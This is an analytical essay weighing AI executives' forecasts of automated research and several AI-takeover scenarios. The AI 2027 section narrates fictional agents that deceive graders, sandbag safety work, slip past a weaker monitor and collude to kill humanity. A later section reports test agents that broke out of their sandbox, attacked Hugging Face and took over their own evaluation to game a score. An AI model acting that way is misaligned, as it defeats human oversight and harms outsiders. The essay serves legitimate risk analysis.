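Soon after OpenAI announced o3, Altman wrote in *Reflections* on 5 January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". VentureBeat (2025) noted that he gave no date. According to Time, OpenAI has usually defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". A company can know how to build such a system and still be years from finishing it, so hardly any later event could prove him wrong. He gave a year only for a weaker claim, that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Programmers began handing whole projects to agents that December, too late to change most companies' output that year.

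Two weeks after the post, Altman told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Fortune (2025) reported that hints from OpenAI employees had started rumours that the company already had AGI.

In June 2025 Altman made a bolder claim in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate about it on social media. But Altman meant that people were using AI to do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI rewriting its own code unaided. Takeoff had not started by the usual definition, because no known AI could yet match human researchers. Altman expected progress to follow one smooth curve and to feel manageable to the people living through it. He also predicted that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able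 to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The 2026 prediction held up well, since an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May of that year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his late 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. On 10 March 2025, in an interview transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he predicted that such AI would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years", between March 2027 and March 2029. Models would then be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work, including tasks that take people months. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, and allowed that progress might stop within months and that people would then spend ten years laughing at him.

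Amodei argued that the trends that had taken models from barely coherent sentences in 2019 to useful programming would continue. Outsiders could see those trends too, so his forecast contained less inside information than his position might suggest. By November 2026 the period he had named had not begun, and the evidence was mixed. AI had done original mathematics, but no model had met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast of two to four years.

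Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is usually more guarded, as Wiblin notes. In early 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or between 2028 and 2030. On a World Economic Forum podcast with Amodei, he said that after AGI arrived "we would be in uncharted territory".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. Its earlier goal was an automated research intern, which OpenAI said it had built in September 2026. OpenAI itself defined the intern, measured its performance and announced the success. Unless the company specifies in advance what an automated researcher must be able to do, outsiders will have trouble telling in 2028 whether it has met the target.

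### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei also made his most disputed prediction in the March 2025 interview. Asked about jobs, he said that "in three to six months" AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the ...". He said people would still have to specify what a program was for, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure, until AI eventually took over those tasks too.

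Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. If he meant all the code in the world, he was badly wrong. Six months after the prediction, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI was writing about 40 per cent of all code and only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is a weak source, but these estimates would have to be far too low for the prediction to have been right.

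The prediction looks more accurate if it is read as applying only to Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt tested this reading in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Amodei had said in September that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Most journalists reported the first statement without this qualification.

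Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had failed. He estimated that AI wrote about 90 per cent of merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about half across the company. The share would be nearer 90 per cent if it included all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away, but people don't usually count those. He based his estimate on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers can't check it either.

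Greenblatt also scored the prediction numerically. If "three to six months" meant a median of four and a half, Amodei's prediction implied about a 65 per cent chance of success within six months and a 35 per cent chance of failure. Greenblatt had expected it to fail, and guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. That means he would have given failure slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, or a little over 70 per cent. He now expected the milestone to take nine to 15 months.

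In the same period, Amodei made the larger claim that teams had become roughly ten times as productive, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. That is hard to reconcile with his explanation that Anthropic still needed its engineers for review, supervision and hard problems. Greenblatt guessed that the teams had become less than twice as productive.

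The later figures look much better for Amodei, though they measure different things:

| When | Who | AI's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei | 90 per cent within three to six months | "The code" |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 70 to 90 per cent | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90 per cent | Code on "many teams" |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50 per cent | Merged code across Anthropic |
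| January 2026 | Boris Cherny of Anthropic | 100 per cent | His own code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80 per cent | Merged code across Anthropic |

Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* (Nolan, 2026), but he is not a typical programmer. Anthropic's own figure for May, "over 80 per cent", may still have been short of 90, and it came 14 months after the prediction and eight months after the latest date the prediction allowed. The prediction was right about the direction, but even at Anthropic the change took more than twice as long as Amodei said it would. This fits Todd's rule that things company leaders expect in six months tend to take six to 18. In 2026 Amodei made the more cautious claim, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that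 AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies".

Greenblatt was less bothered by the missed deadline than by Amodei's failure to admit it. He worried that the same thing would happen with Anthropic's more important forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Some of the company's statements on this were more cautious. The Random Archivist's November 2026 newsletter post, *2027*, cites planning documents in which Anthropic called it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That wording will still have been defensible if AI has done neither by then, because it claimed only that this was plausible.

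### Reports that self-improvement had begun

During 2026, leaders increasingly described recursive self-improvement as already happening in their companies. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still distinguished AI that speeds up its developers' work from AI that designs its own successor. It said "We are not there yet" about AI designing its successor, but said this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

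According to the newsletter The Random Archivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. He said researchers and models were working together on the next models. Two weeks later, on the quarterly earnings call of Google's parent company Alphabet, chief executive Sundar Pichai reportedly said that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected self-improvement to speed this up further over the next 12 months. Both remarks are quoted second-hand, so their exact wording is less certain than that of Amodei's interview.

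Both men were describing self-improvement in the broad sense, with people still involved. Pichai's statement deserves somewhat more weight than a blog post because executives can be sued for misleading investors, although the law protects predictions more than claims about the present. But the newsletter includes no figure for the speed-up, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

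On 12 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. He explained that he had worried AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments were worth running, but that results from a benchmark called TasteVal had reassured him. Performance on TasteVal doubled about every three months when measured by how much computing power AI's experimental choices were worth, but only every 14.6 months when measured by the final quality AI achieved on a fixed budget. The slower rate gives much less support for moving the date a year earlier.

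### Speed as a reason to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies and others signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked for preparations that would make a later slowdown possible, but did not call for an immediate pause.

Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, collects the arguments that followed. Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than that summer's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, another signatory, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at about 40 per cent, a figure he called very approximate. Some critics objected to letting any group decide the pace for everyone else. Samuel Hammond replied that American law did not stop a company from letting AI improve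 itself indefinitely and releasing the result.

Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreement about the letter comes from different expectations of progress. The letter's opponents want what they regard as fast progress, but they picture something far slower than the explosion its supporters fear. People who expect only better chatbots and medicine see drawbacks and no benefit in preparing to slow down, while people who expect years of progress in weeks see it as a basic precaution.

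The Hugging Face break-in also came to light that July, and some people began to ask for more than preparation. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the danger was now great enough for a company to stop developing more capable models even if its rivals carried on, because its example would make it easier for them to stop too. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause and reminded the companies of their promises. In 2025 OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its models reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. In August 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as possibly having reached that level and locked the model down. Altman still intended to release it soon, and OpenAI began the release in September.

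That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) became the first head of a leading company to set out a detailed plan for slowing down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

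His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

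Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little use for the pause that others called for in 2023, because studying the models of that period to prevent serious misbehaviour would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, models could deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something relevant to study.

"Drastically faster" was stronger language than Anthropic used in its technical documents, where it still reported no sustained doubling that month. METR's later estimate was closer to Amodei's description, but METR dated the change to October 2025, well before the summer.

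The other leaders replied quickly. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said it had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, in effect arguing that each company could decide for itself when to wait. ETV Bharat reported in September that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

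Sceptics rejected the assumption that AI was close to being so powerful. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and Gary Marcus has similar doubts. Their record is mixed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI then made, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus was badly wrong about mathematics, but he and LeCun could still be right about work that is harder to check.

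Company leaders, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, also helped write the September paper by Chan and colleagues on an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). The paper is therefore not fully independent of the companies' own warnings. However, it is more careful than most of their leaders' public remarks, because it sets out what might prevent an explosion and calls the outcome far from certain.

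In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed turning these ideas into law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

### What the speakers gain and lose

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the same month as Amodei's second essay, and investors quickly pushed the price 17 per cent above the initial offer. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) gave three possible explanations for the alarming statements about AI. The people making them could be wrong, exaggerating to attract money or attention, or right.

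Companies that sell AI benefit from claims that it will soon do the work of a country of geniuses, and warnings about its dangers can also advertise its power. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, as partly a "positioning statement" for his company. Greenblatt also thought that Amodei had an incentive to make progress look faster than it was. Greenblatt still took the danger seriously, and put the chance of misaligned AI taking over the world within ten years at about 20 per cent.

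Some critics of the warnings have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips used to train AI, and Amodei has called export controls on advanced chips "quite essential". The two men quarrelled in public in 2025, when Amodei accused Huang of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Meta, like Anthropic, is spending heavily to build more capable models, so a slowdown would restrict both companies.

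Supporters of the leaders reply that issuing warnings can hurt their companies. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly accepts this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. In June 2026, the month of Anthropic's report on self-improvement, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the department cited undefined national security concerns. The Council's account doesn't link the order to the warning, so the order is poor evidence that speaking out hurt Anthropic.

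A company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leading one keeps its lead, so it gives up little by asking for such an agreement. It gives up more by letting in outside evaluators before any rival has to. Amodei's position on liability also requires a greater sacrifice, since he opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm and thinks that obeying new safety rules should not protect them from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation only to shield itself from competitors would probably ask for that protection.

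The charge of hype fits the off-the-cuff remarks of Anthropic's leaders better than it fits the company's formal reports. Amodei overstated Claude's share of the code in conversation, whereas METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration. A year earlier, Greenblatt had recommended treating the two kinds of statement differently. He generally believed specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, because the company has more ways of catching errors there, but put little trust in Amodei's unscripted remarks.

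## Scenarios that lead from automated research to AI takeover

Company leaders warned that people might lose control of AI but seldom explained how faster research would lead to that. A few writers have written out the whole sequence as a story, so readers can see which step they doubt. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* set the pattern in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, became the best-known example.

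### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team that was looking for ways to control superhuman AI. His book-length essay argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence could follow within about a year.

He measured progress in factors of ten. The computation used to train leading models had grown roughly threefold each year, and better algorithms had helped about as much. Together they increased "effective compute", the amount of computation that older algorithms would have needed for the same result, about tenfold a year. He also counted "unhobbling", his word for changes that get more out of an existing model, such as giving a chatbot tools. He compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, four years later, to a clever high-school student. Four more years at the same rate would bring another jump of that size, which he thought could produce AI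 able to do an AI researcher's job.

The trends in computation and algorithms were real, but comparing models to students of different ages is imprecise. GPT-4 could pass many of the exams students take but lacked abilities that any student has. Nobody knows how much effective compute a model would need to match a good researcher, or whether any amount would be enough.

The next step was from automated researchers to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner estimated that companies could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, over 100,000 times as many as a leading company employed. He thought they could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This claim is smaller than it sounds, because ten is the fifth root of 100,000, and so each doubling of the workforce would need to speed up progress by only 15 per cent. METR's figures for Anthropic imply almost the same, 16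 per cent, if staff were right about their own productivity. But those figures cover only a 12-fold rise in productivity, and Aschenbrenner's estimate requires the same relationship to hold across a 100,000-fold rise while the supply of chips for experiments grows far more slowly.

Much of the essay is about rivalry between states. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage, and he thought AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, much as it had run the Manhattan Project. He argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment. He thought misalignment was a solvable problem, but that things could still go badly wrong in a rush.

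*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the essay's main predictions against the evidence of mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong. That error matters for the argument about China, because guarding a company's secrets protects a lead only if nobody can download a model nearly as good.

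### The plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has a similar timetable and contest with China, but in one of its endings AI defeats both countries. Scott Alexander, a co-author, told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that company leaders kept predicting AGI within a few years while the public saw only chatbots. The scenario was meant to describe the steps in between. He also wanted it to be right, though he said such forecasts usually end in humiliation.

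Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later.

The main character is OpenBrain, an invented American company that concentrates on AI that can do AI research. It builds a series of systems, each of which helps to make the next:

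| Date in the story | System | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well but needs close management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

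The last column covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which does not speed up. With Agent-2, algorithmic progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI, so overall progress is about twice as fast, the average of 3 and 1.

*AI 2027* allows for bottlenecks. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of research, because coding is just one part of the work and experiments need chips. Agent-4's 300,000 copies think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience about a year each week.

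China falls behind because it has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its government brings the country's AI companies together, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. From then on, OpenBrain and the White House believe that any delay would help China.

### How the story's AI becomes misaligned

OpenBrain gives each system a written list of goals and rules, then trains it to follow them. The company can observe what a system does but cannot check whether it has adopted the rules or only learned to score well. Agent-1 flatters its users, and in a few artificial tests it hides evidence that it failed a task. Agent-3 gets better at deceiving the people who grade it, though it has no long-term plan against them.

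Training has rewarded Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at hard tasks and advancing AI research, so it comes to care about these and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance to work around. A forum summary, *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, describes it as hostile to its developers but outwardly obedient. Agent-4 reasons in streams of numbers that people cannot read. OpenBrain assigns Agent-3 to monitor it, but Agent-3 is less capable and can't read the numbers either.

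OpenBrain then gives Agent-4 most of the work of designing Agent-5, including making it safe. Agent-4 sees a chance to build a successor that will serve its own aims instead of the company's. The staff become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been deliberately holding back. An employee leaks the findings to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

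The story has two endings, depending on this vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to carry on because China is only months behind. The company makes superficial fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs and builds Agent-5. Agent-5 is so useful that the government and the military come to rely on it. It negotiates a false peace with China's equally misaligned AI, and the two countries build huge numbers of robots and factories. In 2030, once the AIs no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

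In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers cut off its copies' private means of communication, catch it lying and shut it down. They bring in outside experts and build new systems that reason in readable English. These are less capable at first but eventually lead to a superintelligence that obeys its makers. This outcome still leaves the small committee with enormous power. The authors, who recommend neither ending, wrote the race ending first and added this one to show a more hopeful outcome from much the same starting point.

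The two endings share everything up to the vote, so even within the story, fast research is not enough to cause a takeover. In the race ending, the visible takeover comes long after the decision that makes it possible. Rodriguez summarised the plot as AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030, but in that ending people have probably lost their last good chance to change course by the end of 2027.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

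The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress had gone about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
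| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company ahead of its rivals by | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The prediction in the first row was the least accurate. The best score was 72 per cent when the authors made the prediction, so it rose by about a fifth as much as they expected. They also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought the help had only just reached the level they had assumed for the start of the story.

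The 65 per cent figure comes from averaging by category, which the authors preferred because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Progress on METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success was 66 per cent of the predicted pace according to the graph the authors originally published, which contained a mistake, and 104 per cent according to the corrected line.

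In the story, takeoff runs from January to December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If events move at 65 per cent of the story's speed, those figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the group thought AI-driven acceleration was now ahead of the story's.

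These grades provide very little evidence about takeover. "AI 2027" based the events of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends and warned that the rest was much less certain and could plausibly happen five times faster or slower than depicted. Kokotajlo's earlier record has the same limitation. Astral Codex Ten assessed his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI and listed mistakes such as putting American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 instead of 2022. That forecast stopped at 2026, before any takeoff.

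The prediction that OpenBrain would be months ahead does affect the ending, because that lead is part of the reason it can slow down. If the real leaders are within two months of each other, a company that stopped to investigate its own Agent-4 would lose first place almost immediately, unless its rivals stopped too.

### Why speed could lead to takeover

If research became ten times as fast, finding, understanding and correcting a hidden fault might take six months, during which AI would advance as much as it once did in five years. By the time the correction was ready, companies would be using very different systems. Meetings, court cases and legislation would take as long as they do now.

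People could ask AI to do the checking, and at that pace they might have no choice. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Paul Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. But AI checkers may share the faults of the systems they check, particularly if the same company trained both in similar ways. A thousand copies of one system also provide much less protection than a thousand independent people. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three systems, only about ten minds would be making almost every decision.

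Faults can also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose that each time an AI trains its successor, there is a 5 per cent chance of introducing a harmful aim that nobody notices and that all later systems inherit. After ten generations, the risk is about 40 per cent. Those ten generations might take ten years at today's pace, but one year in an intelligence explosion. This calculation illustrates the worry but doesn't measure the actual risk, because real checks could also remove inherited faults.

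A misaligned AI would face a problem similar to its developers', however. If nobody knows how to give a successor reliable aims, Agent-4 might not know either, and it could lose control of Agent-5. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's authors, discusses whether AIs could align their successors. If they could not, a cautious misaligned AI might have its own reason to delay.

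### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious real evidence for this part of the argument is the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and got onto the internet, and about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents also interfered with OpenAI's own systems, and according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), they ended up in full control of the test meant to evaluate them.

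The agents' aim seems to have been modest. Christiano describes them as cheating to get a good score, and METR concluded after an investigation in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The incident shows that many agents can organise themselves without instructions, escape from a closed environment and harm outsiders while pursuing a goal as trivial as a test score. This answers the objection that AI would need something like hatred or ambition to do anything so drastic. But OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so the task called for hacking, and one incident cannot show how often agents would do this during ordinary work.

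In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe the incident as having almost the same structure as an attempted takeover. The main differences are large ones, in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not try to take control of everything, but Christiano argues that training could remove them. A system that gets a better score by cheating learns to cheat, and when trainers punish the cheating they catch, it sometimes learns to hide its cheating better. A more capable system might then find that the surest way to keep a score it got by cheating is to stop people from correcting it.

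Mowshowitz expects many people to reject the claim that such an incident could grow until it was irreversible, and he lists several ways it might not. The AI could get its reward and lose interest in further control. It could decide that the risks were too great, or come to want something broader than a score. People could also notice in time. OpenAI did recover from the July incident and changed how it tests agents. Speed matters because people learn from small disasters only if they have time to apply the lesson before more capable systems arrive.

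### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the main rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can remain in control of it without drastic measures.

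Their argument separates inventing AI methods from building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Each has its own pace, and a sudden advance in methods does not speed up the others by the same amount. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In areas such as medicine, organisations adopt even simple statistical tools slowly because mistakes can kill. Self-driving cars needed years of supervised driving on real roads, however quickly their software improved.

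Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence would give AI overwhelming power. People are already far more capable than their ancestors because they have better tools, and they will have AI tools too. They expect chance to limit AI as much as it limits well-trained people in tasks such as predicting elections. They think many future jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI, with methods such as audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on access, which engineers already use for other dangerous systems. An AI that badly misunderstood its instructions should fail at minor work long before anyone gave it important work.

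Slow adoption is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but a weaker one against the first half of *AI 2027*, where the only customer that matters is OpenBrain, the company that built the AI. OpenBrain doesn't need approval from a hospital or regulator to deploy Agent-4, and its staff already know how to use it. Programmers gave real AI agents whole projects within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5's release, so adoption can be quick where work is digital and mistakes do little harm.

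In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the argument about regulation very strong, but notes that regulation delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years. Many jobs need no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those jobs to persuade regulators elsewhere.

The idea that AI will fail first in minor work depends on it behaving the same way when more is at stake, and Agent-4 is dangerous because it behaves differently. No real system is known to have kept up such a deception for long, but the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had given them a real job. OpenAI believed it already had limits on access. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that this shows poor engineering, which a company can fix.

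The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in late 2025, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. So much of their dispute is about how soon it will arrive. The evidence since then is mixed. AI has had little effect on total output and employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before.

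### Physical limits, rivals and AI help with safety

A takeover would require control of the physical world, and AI can't build factories by thinking alone. *AI 2027* partly accepts this, since its AIs wait until 2030 to act openly and get their factories and robots because governments choose to build them. Physical limits would therefore delay when AI could do without people, but they would not necessarily help people who had already handed important decisions to a system they wrongly trusted. Christiano points to advantages that don't depend on factories, such as hacking, politics and persuasion.

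AI might also take longer to go from human-level to superhuman ability. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has estimated the time between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is obviously better than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it will be under a year and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under four years. A four-year gap would leave far more time to find faults than a gap of months.

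Another objection is that no single AI could win because there will be many of them. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan (a different person from Arvind Narayanan) calls AI a "multiplayer game". He expects AI to start improving itself within a year, yet he puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at zero. He argues that someone has to pay for every data centre, so the market will prevent any one AI from taking control of the future.

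Rival AIs would make it harder for one system to seize control secretly, but they would protect people only if some of them sided with people. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. The Hugging Face agents cooperated without instructions to do so. Competition also gives companies less time for safety.

The most hopeful objection is that AI will speed up safety research as well. The ratio between the two speeds then matters. If capabilities improve ten times as fast as before and safety research moves five times as fast, a correction that once took six months takes 1.2 months. In that time AI advances as much as it used to in a year. That is twice the progress it used to make during a correction, but much less than the five years' worth it would make if safety research had not sped up.

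Safety research may be harder to speed up than research that makes AI more capable. Automated tests can show within hours whether a change makes training more efficient, but nobody has an automated test for whether an AI will stay honest when it would benefit from lying. Companies also have to trust the AI that does the research, so in the slowdown ending they accept less capable systems whose reasoning they can read. Whether real companies would do the same depends on how much capability they would lose, which nobody knows.

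### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Paul Christiano attracted attention because he had long been one of the more moderate voices in this debate and because of his broad experience in the field. He helped invent the training from human feedback that made chatbots useful, led AI safety work for the US government, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Speaking for himself, he gave three public lectures in Toronto that November and a long interview to Dwarkesh Patel.

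In the first lecture he said that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as one person opposing the US military. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of takeover would be about even. He expected them to be more careful, but still called the risk exceptionally high.

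In the interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed development. He described the risk of losing control in that time as more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if companies went ahead at full speed. If only a superintelligent AI could take over, a 10 per cent risk would imply about a 30 per cent chance of takeover if superintelligence arrived within the year.

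It is hard to tell how far these numbers had moved. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a catastrophic loss of control a 4 per cent chance within one year and 15 per cent within three. As a ratio, 4 per cent is already slightly closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, so his vague phrase in November might describe a small change or a large one. He has no mathematical model of the risk and says any figure is a subjective opinion.

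He gave three main pieces of evidence for greater urgency:

- AI made more progress in mathematics during October, he said, than people had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if AI research went the same way.
- On a test from the Center for AI Safety, made of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI went from doing under 2 per cent acceptably to around 40 per cent in a year.
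- METR had found that Anthropic's progress sped up despite diminishing returns and limited computing power.

As a result, he raised his estimate of the chance that research would keep accelerating from one half to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

This evidence is mainly about speed. Mathematics is a favourable case because checking a proof needs no expensive experiment. Christiano acknowledges that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power, but points out that companies are putting far more effort into automating it. The freelance test is more surprising because agents have usually done badly on varied commercial work, but completing a freelance job does not require choosing which research to pursue. Christiano connects speed to takeover by citing how AI systems behave in training and the Hugging Face incident, which make misalignment more believable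 but don't show how likely a successful takeover would be.

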